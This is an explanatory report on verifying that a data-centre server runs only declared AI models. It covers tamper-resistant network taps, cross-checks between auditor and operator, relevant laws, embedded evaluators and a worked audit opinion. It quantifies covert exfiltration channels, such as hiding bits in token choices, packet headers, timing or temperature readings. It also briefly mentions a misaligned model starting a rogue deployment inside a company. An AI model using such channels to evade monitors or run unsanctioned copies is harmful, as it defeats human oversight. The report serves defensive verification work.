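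A serious breach can involve very little data. If a model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each token takes about 17.6 bits to send. The 10,000 hidden tokens a day in the earlier example come to 22 kilobytes, or about two bits a second.

A cap on traffic volume would therefore not help. It can slow the theft of a frontier model's weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes, but 22 kilobytes would fit under any cap that still lets customers use the service. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that caps use only the amount and rate of communication, whereas a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, typically collects its content as well.

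### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues' design, the Secure Gateway Device, would record traffic on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Customers' traffic usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the site decrypts it. The device would sit just behind that gateway, where it could read the traffic.

Suppose the declared model has just produced one token of an answer:

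1. The server wraps the token in about 200 bytes of formatting and sends it towards the gateway as a packet.
2. Inside the device, a component called the active warden overwrites header fields that the sender was free to choose, such as port and sequence numbers, and sets any padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right connection.
3. The warden holds the packet briefly, perhaps for 10 milliseconds, and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets can't carry a message.
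4. A hash processor takes the contents of this packet and its neighbours, perhaps 150 packets in all, and computes one hash.
5. The hash goes to the auditor over a separate optical fibre. The auditor and the operator each record when it arrives.
6. The packet goes on to the gateway, which encrypts it and sends it to the customer.

Rewriting the header matters because an operator can hide data in it. When a data centre opens a connection, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and each choice can carry nearly 15 bits. An operator could send out the 10,000 hidden tokens by choosing the ports for about 12,000 connections.

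The warden needs random numbers for these values, because outsiders could hijack connections if the values were predictable. But whoever supplied the random numbers could use them to send messages. The operator and the auditor therefore each contribute a device that commits to a number. Once both devices have committed, they reveal their numbers, and the warden uses a combination of the two.

### How each side checks the other's equipment

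The operator has as much reason to be suspicious as the auditor does, because the auditor's hash processor reads customers' conversations. An optical splitter on the fibre to the auditor gives the operator a copy of everything sent. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

The hash processor could still signal through the timing of the hashes, so the operator's equipment re-times them on the way out. Another splitter returns a copy of the hashes to the hash processor, which checks whether the operator has altered them.

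The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them. It has no processor to tamper with, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya of MIRI argues for such parts in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and in Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

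A hash can reveal the data behind it if that data is easy to guess. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the auditor could hash all 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. Hashing 100 packets together removes the problem.

### Answering a challenge, and what it costs

The auditor can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets and the model has sent two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator looks up which answers the hash covers and sends both prompts and both answers to a protected facility, which re-runs the model, rebuilds the packet stream and compares its hash with the recorded one. The auditor sees the result of the comparison but not the conversations.

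The operator has to keep all that data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage for 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own packet. In a year, the operator would store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic and the auditor up to 200 petabytes of hashes. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Sending several tokens per packet, or hashing longer runs of packets, would greatly reduce these amounts.

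Scaled down to the example host's eight GPUs, the yearly traffic is about 100 terabytes, which fits on four large drives costing about €2,000 in total. The taps should also be cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of taps at the edge of a site is below 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost.

These are estimates for a device that doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They point out that other researchers have built active wardens that run at that speed, and that stock exchanges use similar hardware to record trades. They still call for tests of the complete system and for security specialists to attack it.

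### What could still get out

Cankaya and colleagues write that a tap at the edge of the site "does not (directly) prevent covert workloads, but rather the exfiltration of their results". The protection against exfiltration has gaps, and they estimate the size of several.

The largest potential leak is through the model's own answers. If the facility accepts replays that only nearly match, the operator can encode a message by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from other research that about 0.1 bits per token would get past the check. For a site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that comes to about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

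Packet timing is a smaller problem. The operator could encode up to 19 bits in the number of packets that leave in each 10-millisecond window, and potentially far more in the order in which packets from different connections leave. The warden can prevent most of this by fixing the number of packets per connection and their order. The operator could also break off answers at chosen points and blame faulty hardware, but at normal failure rates that would carry only about one kilobit a day from the whole site.

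However, the design doesn't limit messages hidden in incoming requests. A user can put a coded instruction for a hidden model in a prompt, and the device will record the prompt without removing the code. A future warden might reword prompts while keeping their meaning, though this could make the answers worse.

Some outgoing data also doesn't come from a computation that a facility could re-run. Cankaya and colleagues give GPU temperatures as an example and leave limits on them to the agreement's rules. Those rules would need to be strict. If the example host reported eight temperatures a second and the operator controlled one bit of each, the readings could carry about 39,000 tokens a day, nearly four times the example threshold.

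The design also assumes that guards, cameras and inspections prevent data from leaving except through the device. Otherwise, an operator might send data out using radio signals, the power lines or even heat. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, with parts costing less than 1 per cent of the monitored cluster. According to Cankaya's overview, holding such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. That may be enough to protect a large model's weights, but one kilobit a second could carry almost five million tokens a day.

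### Taps inside the cluster

A tap at the edge records requests and answers, but not the computation between them. Baker and colleagues describe taps that would sit closer to the chips and record random samples of everything going in and out of them. The samples would include kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU what to calculate. In principle, the samples could show which computation took place even if its results never left the building.

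A tap is harder to build the closer it is to the chip. Links between GPUs, or between a GPU and its memory, carry terabytes a second, and Nvidia keeps its own link designs private. Links between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second and use more open standards. Even so, Baker and colleagues calculate that each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds if it recorded everything, so the taps would have to sample the data or process it as it arrives.

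The auditor would then have to work out from the kernels and data whether the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. The auditor might predict from the declared code what the taps should record, or reconstruct the code from the recordings, but neither method is ready to use.

Confidential computing makes the recordings harder to read because it encrypts the traffic between a CVM and its GPUs. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could disclose some keys to its own chips for the check, or switch off confidential computing in normal operation. Switching it off would remove the protection that attested audits depend on. Taps between servers would also miss most of what happens on the example host, where a model can run on all eight GPUs without its internal traffic leaving the server.

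Cankaya and colleagues also build on the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues, which likewise commit the operator to a record of a cluster's traffic. One scheme that Harack and colleagues consider feasible within a few years needs purpose-built verification hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run private checks. Cankaya's overview tries to avoid shared trust there too, by proposing at least three small, isolated clusters inside the operator's own site, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. A result leaves only if all the clusters agree.

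### Likely to be caught, or too small to matter

No version of this scheme would make cheating impossible, and Cankaya's overview doesn't aim for that. It asks only that any evasion be very likely to be caught or too small to have consequences. The argument relies on a model from cryptography called the covert adversary, a party willing to cheat only if it can avoid being found out. Such a party holds back when

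chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Unlike an open attacker, who can fail many times and try again, a covert cheater has to succeed every time, because one failure reveals the cheating. An auditor can therefore combine several imperfect checks. The overview concedes, however, that a state could practise its attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment and use only those that work reliably.

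The scheme needs nearly exact replay, which drew the strongest objection in the comments on the overview. One commenter argued that exactness has to hold across the whole software stack, including mathematical libraries, communication between chips and every custom kernel. In the commenter's view, one unpredictable component breaks exact replay, and any software update can bring the problem back unnoticed. The commenter expected this requirement to burden honest and forbidden work alike and to push both onto unmonitored machines.

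Cankaya replied that software for answering queries generally gives the same results under the same conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports this for two widely used programs, without settings that slow them down. To reproduce a result, the auditor has to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions and how many requests the model handled in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the model is serving customers, and the operator can log it. The code must also avoid operations in which several processors update the same number in an unpredictable order.

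The commenter accepted this for answering queries but maintained that training is harder, partly because each step depends on the ones before it. That distinction seems fair for now. The example host only serves a model, so the objection is weaker there. However, Cankaya's demonstration of exact replay used a model with just four billion parameters and software not yet optimized for speed.

Exact replay might also reveal undeclared use of the declared model, which is hard to detect with physical sensors. An operator could add an undeclared request to a batch of declared ones. The larger batch can change rounding, and so change the last digits of the model's internal values. If the operator has already committed to samples of those values, a replay with the declared batch size may not match them.

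Other commenters worried more about false alarms. The overview proposes that AI agents judge whether recorded work broke the rules, and these agents will sometimes accuse honest operators. A patient cheater could stay within the normal level of false alarms until the auditor learned to ignore them. The staged disclosures described earlier are meant to settle such cases, but the overview leaves most of the procedure to later negotiation.

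Another commenter asked about an honest operator whose model misbehaves. If the model did harm through permitted channels, its traffic would still replay perfectly, and the risk of getting caught might not deter it.

### The method on one server

To audit only the example host, the auditor has to draw the boundary around that host, not at the edge of the site. A second model on the host could exchange messages with another server in the same building, and that traffic would never reach a device at the site's edge. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a single server as a first demonstration, so the design allows for this.

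Data can leave the host by many routes, including its network cards and management controllers. Since the declared model fits on one server, the operator could disconnect and seal most of these routes and send all remaining traffic through one tapped link. The drives need seals too, because someone could carry one out of the building.

Because the traffic is encrypted, the audited software would have to change. In the Cambridge protocol described earlier, customers encrypt their prompts directly to the enclave, so a tap would record only ciphertext, and a second CVM's ciphertext would look no different. Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator store the session keys for later checks, but in the Cambridge protocol those keys exist only inside the audited CVM, so the CVM would have to save them for the protected facility. Customers would have to accept that the facility could decrypt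 their conversations later.

Attestation also makes the tap more effective by limiting the operator's ability to hide messages in the model's output. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, the host produces 16,000 tokens a second. If the operator could hide 0.1 bits in each token, it could send out the 10,000 hidden tokens in under two minutes. But if the auditor has reviewed the serving software and its measurement covers everything relevant, the operator can't make that software hide messages in its word choices, and the hypervisor can't edit answers that the CVM has already encrypted.

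| How the second model's output leaves | Would the auditor find out? |
|---|---|
| Openly, over the tapped link | Yes, if a challenge includes one of its packets, because no declared job reproduces it |
| As a prompt that the declared model repeats | Only if the auditor also traces the prompt to an incoming packet |
| In header fields or packet timing | Probably not, but the warden erases most of the message |
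| In the declared model's choice of words | Yes with exact replay, perhaps not with approximate replay |
| In temperature readings | No, unless the rules ban or round them |
| Through an untapped port, by radio or on a drive | Not from the tap, only through physical inspection |
| As a single yes or no, or not at all | No |

Even if a hidden model sends its output openly, the auditor could take weeks to find it. At full load, with one token per packet, the host sends about 1.4 billion packets a day. If 10,000 of them come from the hidden model, an auditor who checks 3,200 packets at random each day has about a 2 per cent daily chance of picking one of them. Over 30 days, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. A 90 per cent daily chance would take roughly 318,000 checks a day, and each check might mean re-running much of an answer.

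The last row of the table covers a model still in training and one whose answer is valuable even if only one bit long. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that replays could limit both indirectly by accounting for nearly all of the hardware's time. But on the example host, the hidden model fits in the spare memory and needs so little bandwidth that replays alone are unlikely to rule it out. The auditor would have to combine the tap with memory challenges or power measurements.

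## Choose the checks for the access available, and write the opinion

Some of the checks above need only a network connection to the example host, while others need someone to open its case. A law, a contract or the operator's goodwill determines which checks an auditor can use, and therefore how much the auditor can claim.

### Three levels of access

With remote attestation only, the auditor stays outside the company, sends nonces, receives signed reports and relies on approved test code inside the audited CVM. An embedded auditor works inside the company and can also re-run jobs, talk to staff, and read the hypervisor's log and the scheduling, storage and billing records. In an inspection, the auditor also opens the server, seals it and attaches meters and probes.

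In the table, an inspector is assumed to have all the access an embedded auditor has. In practice, a treaty inspector might be allowed to install sensors without ever seeing the operator's logs.

| Hidden workload | Remote attestation only | Embedded auditor with system access | Inspection with sensors and seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second CVM on the same host | GPU use covered while all eight GPUs report to the audited CVM | Also appears in the hypervisor's log, unless someone has altered the log | Also shows on a power meter when the host should be idle |
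| Second process on a shared GPU | Covered only if the approved software can't start one | Re-runs expose overstated jobs that could hide it | A current probe may catch training, but nobody has tested one on a second serving model |
| Model on the CPUs only | Limited by the memory left outside the audited CVM | Hypervisor's log and records of processor time | Power meter when idle, network tap when the model sends output |
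| Unlisted device | Not covered | Purchase records, and records that another company keeps | Covered by a physical count, then by seals |
| Another site | Not covered | Purchase records, electricity and rent bills, and staff | Not covered by anything fitted to this host |

Remote attestation works surprisingly well against a second CVM that needs GPUs, but it doesn't help against an unlisted device or another site. The embedded auditor's checks are weaker than they look in the table because most of the records belong to the operator, so they are better at exposing a careless operator than a dishonest one. A second process on a shared GPU is hard to rule out at every level of access, and I expect a well-advised cheat to choose it.

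### Checks that fail together

Suppose three checks each miss a hidden model 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. But if all three also fail whenever one shared assumption is false, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is, they all miss the model 10.7 per cent of the time. A fourth check that depends on the same assumption would only reduce this to 10.1 per cent.

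| Assumption | Checks that fail if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody has forged or copied a chip maker's key | GPU identities, assignment of GPUs to one CVM, measured hypervisor, attested logger |
| The parts list is complete | Assignment of GPUs to one CVM, memory challenge, the capacity figure in the residual |
| Nobody has edited the operator's records to agree | Matching of scheduler, hypervisor and billing records |
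| Nobody has reached the hardware unobserved | Seals, power meter, current probe, network tap and attestation |
| Nothing undeclared ran during the reference recording | Current signature check, and thresholds for the timing tests |

Unobserved physical access weakens the checks most, because it can defeat both the sensors and the attestations, which look independent. Vendor keys are a particular problem in audits between states. Gloria Z thinks relying only on hardware vendors based in one country is probably unacceptable.

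An auditor with a limited budget should therefore choose checks that depend on different assumptions. On the example host, GPU attestations, a power meter and the storage company's records are better than three kinds of attestation. Random challenges also help. Gloria Z points out that they force a cheating operator to keep one false account consistent across every signal at once.

### What laws and agreements give auditors

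Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the assessment, but it can forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

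The audit covers internal use. The engrossed text (the version before signature) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. An auditor could reasonably ask how the developer knows which models its staff are running. However, the text provides for access to materials and doesn't mention inspecting machines. The required report covers compliance, deviations and internal controls, but not how much activity might be missing from the developer's records.

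The Act also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the Act would cover the 100-billion-parameter hidden model only if the developer had trained it on more than about 170 trillion tokens. The treaty threshold used earlier, 10^24 operations, is a hundred times lower. State officials receive the audit report with the developer's redactions, so they might not see a residual even if the auditor had calculated one.

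DLA Piper (2026) found no other US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. A discussion draft in Congress would have the federal government license organisations to carry out such audits, and Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

A California bill on registering AI auditors became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version defined the covered audits as those required by another state statute. If the final law kept that definition, clients can use the registry to check an auditor's standing, but it won't give the auditor access to a data centre. Latham & Watkins list no third-party audit requirement in California's frontier AI law.

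Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. But it can only evaluate a model that someone has identified. The duties in the EU's AI Act also apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to make that more precise. Evaluators could query the model and receive minimal information, see some of its internal computations, or have full access to its internals and comprehensive information about it. Even full access covers only one model, so an evaluator could study every weight and still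 not know about a second model on the same server, although details of how the company deploys its models might offer a clue.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but reports that questions about funding, access and reporting are unanswered. Under the accord, an auditor can therefore check for undeclared models only if the company chooses to give it enough access to do so.

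### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Such access would suit a completeness audit well, because an employee can follow leads that management didn't suggest.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR such access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the commercially sensitive material it can't publish. A residual depends on figures of that kind, so an embedded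 auditor might be able to calculate one but not be free to publish it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments:

- Apollo will test four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' control, using models and training checkpoints that OpenAI has selected.
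- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI also plans to have it assess the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations. None of the four has the job of finding models that OpenAI hasn't named.

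Apollo comes closest to addressing completeness, since one of its claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment within an AI company. That risk depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. But Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and a rogue copy could be running outside all three.

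Staff might know about a server that is missing from the records, so evaluators' access to them matters. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees without prior approval contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. One critic told the station that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

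Before the programme began, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they thought they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard about the dismissals may be less willing to tell an auditor about an unlisted machine. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary, but argues that it falls short of the September promise.

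### What companies want to keep confidential

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies fear embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The companies also wanted a say over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

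The security worries have some basis. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to list seven kinds of risk from outside access, including stolen credentials and access that continues after the evaluation ends. An auditor's account on the hypervisor would be a valuable target for anyone exploiting either risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts that disable themselves, on-site reading rooms and records of every file an auditor opens.

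Companies may find it easier to accommodate a completeness auditor than an evaluator who studies a model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes companies refusing access to model internals because it could expose trade secrets. To look for a second model, the auditor mostly needs to know when virtual machines started, how much memory they took and which parts are in the server. That information is sensitive too, but a rival couldn't rebuild the model from it.

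Publication terms matter more, because a completeness opinion has to say what the auditor couldn't check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

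### Auditors who come back

The operator can reconfigure the server the morning after an audit ends. Rinberg proposes leaving an automated check running between visits. An auditor with access to the company's data and part of its code works out which questions are worth asking and turns one into a program that runs in a TEE. The program might release a single bit each week. On the example host, that bit could show whether the hypervisor started any virtual machine that wasn't on the agreed list.

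The auditor then returns periodically to confirm that the check is still connected to the production system and to look for new questions. These visits are needed because an operator could disconnect the check from the real hypervisor and feed it an old log, and the TEE would keep producing valid attestations and reporting that nothing was wrong.

If the auditor comes every 90 days on a known date, the operator can disconnect the check for almost the whole interval. Random visits are much harder to exploit, because even with one every 13 days on average, the operator has only a 10 per cent chance of going 30 days without a visit. The auditor could also run a positive control, which means having someone start an unlisted virtual machine and seeing whether that week's bit changes.

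A commenter on Rinberg's post objected that letting each party submit its own data would make tampering too easy, and suggested that the box connect to the data centre and make many queries itself. The objection seems right to me as far as completeness is concerned, since an operator who chooses the files can leave out the log that records the second CVM. But queries alone don't solve the problem if the operator's software answers them, so the box should also receive data from the power meter and the storage company. Rinberg also acknowledges that a language model in a box may lack the context to understand how a company's scheduler allocates computing. Someone who has worked in the building may still have to explain that.

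### One month's audit of the example host

The following example audit uses invented results. It tests the claim drafted earlier for 1 to 30 September, with the same threshold (0.03 per cent of the GPUs' memory bandwidth on any day) and the same adversary (a dishonest company that has not altered the chips). The auditor has system access and may inspect the hardware and install a power meter, but has no network tap.

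1. On 31 August, inspectors open the server, match its eight GPUs to the parts list, seal the case and fit the meter. On 1 October, they find the seals intact.
2. Before the period starts, a colleague runs positive controls. The testers catch all 29 hidden runs when the host is supposed to be idle, but only 12 of 29 when the declared model is busy. The auditor therefore relies on the meter only for idle time.
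3. During the month, the auditor sends 720 attestation requests at random times, with a deadline too short for the operator to restart the audited CVM and return a borrowed GPU. Outside the half-hour shutdown on 14 September, all eight GPUs answer from the audited CVM every time.
4. After the operator has committed to its records, the auditor picks 300 five-minute stretches of declared work at random and re-runs them on an identical server, which takes 25 hours. All the outputs match, but the evaluation batches need only three-quarters of the time that the operator declared.

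The table divides the host's 5,760 GPU-hours by use and gives the residual for each part.

| Part of the month | GPU-hours | Residual | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the declared model | 4,800 | 96 | Re-runs establish the time needed only to within 2 per cent |
| Evaluation batches | 720 | 191 | Re-runs took a quarter less time, and the same 2 per cent margin applies |
| Declared idle time | 236 | 6 | Slow work could hide in the normal variation of idle power |
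| Audited CVM shut down on 14 September | 4 | 2 | An engineer ran an undeclared test for 15 minutes |
| False work that the sample could have missed | | 55 | 1 per cent of the 5,520 GPU-hours of declared work |
| Total | 5,760 | 350 | |

During idle time, up to 2.6 per cent of the capacity could be in use without standing out, based on the earlier estimates that power normally varies by 260 watts and that each per cent of bandwidth draws 100 watts. The last row reflects the sample size. If 1 per cent of the declared work were false, 300 random draws would include some of it about 95 per cent of the time.

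The residual is 350 GPU-hours, or 6.1 per cent of the month's capacity. This is about 200 times the threshold, which allows 26 seconds a day at full speed, or about 1.7 GPU-hours in the month. With 350 GPU-hours, the 100 GB hidden model could produce about 60 million tokens, even if it handled only one conversation at a time.

The batches contribute more than half of the total. The power trace shows the GPUs busy for the full three hours each night, but it can't distinguish slow code from a second model. If attestation showed that a slow version of the code had run, the residual would fall to about 173 GPU-hours, still far above the threshold.

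The attestations give a tighter limit on a second CVM. With 720 random requests and no failures, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that GPUs were missing from the audited CVM for no more than about 0.4 per cent of the time, or 24 GPU-hours. Adding the engineer's test brings the total to 26 GPU-hours.

Less access would have weakened the result. Without the power meter, the auditor couldn't have verified any of the idle time, and the residual would have been 582 GPU-hours, or 10.1 per cent. With remote attestation alone, the auditor could still have shown that a second CVM used at most 28 GPU-hours, counting the whole shutdown on 14 September. But a second model inside the audited CVM could have used almost any amount of GPU time, unless the auditor had reviewed all the software allowed to run there.

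None of these figures covers the two Intel processors. Even if a memory test showed the hypervisor kept no more than 64 GB for itself, the 50 GB version of the hidden model could have run on those processors all month.

### Two versions of the opinion

The operator would probably like to publish something like this:

> We used hardware attestation to verify the operator's server throughout September 2026. The server ran only the declared model, and no unauthorised AI activity took place.

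The auditor did use hardware attestation, and every report was genuine. But the reports came at 720 separate moments, so they don't support "throughout". They are evidence of what ran, while "only" implies that nothing else did. The engineer's test makes the last clause false, and that clause also covers processors that nobody measured. A reader also can't tell which server the auditor examined.

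The evidence supports a longer and less comfortable statement:

> We examined one server, identified by the serial numbers in the annex, from 1 to 30 September 2026. We express no opinion on any other machine or period. Every stretch of declared work that we re-ran produced the declared output. The evaluation batches took a quarter less time than the operator had declared. On 14 September, an engineer ran an undeclared model for 15 minutes. Undeclared work could have used up to 350 GPU-hours, or 6.1 per cent of the capacity of the server's eight GPUs. The agreed threshold was 0.03 per cent of their memory bandwidth on any day, so we cannot conclude that the declaration is complete to the agreed standard. We do not conclude that undeclared work on that scale took place. No more than 26 of those GPU-hours could have gone to a confidential virtual machine other than the audited one. We set no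 limit on work by the server's network cards or its Intel processors, and a model of up to 64 GB could have run on the processors. The 350-hour and 26-hour limits each rest on sampling that gives 95 per cent confidence. Both assume that nobody altered the chips, opened the server without breaking a seal, or forged or copied a manufacturer's key. If any of these assumptions is false, all of the server's capacity may be unaccounted for.

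An honest operator with slow evaluation code would receive the same opinion as one that had hidden a model, because the auditor can't tell the two apart on this evidence. The operator can see from the table which items to fix before the next audit.

If the operator has the 350 removed as commercially sensitive, the auditor should state in the published opinion that they calculated a residual, that it exceeded the threshold, and that the operator withheld it. Otherwise readers may assume the missing figure is small.

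The same evidence could support a favourable opinion on a different claim. At full speed, the residual 350 GPU-hours amount to about 1.3 × 10^21 operations, roughly one eight-hundredth of the treaty's training threshold of 10^24. This would be well within an agreement that limited undeclared training on this server to 10^22 operations a month. But about 800 servers with the same residual could together reach the treaty threshold in a month, and a data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers of this size. An inspector responsible for the whole site would have to add up the residuals before signing.
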